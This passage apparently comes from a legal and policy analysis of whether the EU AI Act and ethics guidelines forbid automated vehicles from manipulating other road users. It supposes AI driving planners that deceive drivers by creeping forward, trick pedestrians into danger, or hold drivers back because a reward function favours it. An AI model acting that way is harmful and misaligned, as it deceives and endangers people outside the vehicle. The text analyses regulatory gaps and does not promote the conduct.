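Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

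Few driving manoeuvres would meet all these conditions. Creeping forward only to test another driver's reaction may deceive that driver, but it usually causes just a second of needless braking. A close cut-in can cause serious harm, but it does so through coercion rather than by impairing an informed decision. The manoeuvre most likely to meet them all is tricking a pedestrian into stepping out or waiting somewhere dangerous.

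The Article 5 ban on manipulation probably does not apply to type-approved vehicles anyway. Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older laws, and Article 5 is not among them. Those laws include Regulation 2018/858, under which the EU approves new motor vehicles. A planner in such a vehicle is a safety component, so it appears to fall within the exception. A court could still apply the ban despite this wording if it decided that lawmakers never meant to permit manipulation in cars.

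The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but they don't include the ban on manipulation, which is in a different chapter. The UN regulation is likely to matter more in practice, because EU vehicle approval incorporates UN rules (European Commission, 2025).

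A car could therefore hold another driver back purely because its reward function favours doing so, while keeping a safe distance and obeying every traffic rule. None of the British, Californian or EU provisions above clearly forbids this or requires the company to disclose it. Britain's offence of inconsiderate driving comes closest to forbidding it, because it can apply when a driver only inconveniences someone.

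### What the official ethics bodies said

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. It held that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which protects pedestrians and others outside the car. It also warned against degrading a person to "a mere network element" when it discussed whether the state could require people to use automated transport. The phrase also fits the objection to treating drivers as movable parts of a traffic plan.

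The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020. The group called for clear standards for testing on open roads and for cars to reduce the inequality in risk between road users, for instance by giving cyclists more space. Its recommendations on informed consent concern personal data, so a cyclist could use them to ask what a car had recorded about her, but not to find out whether it had moved towards her to see how she would react.
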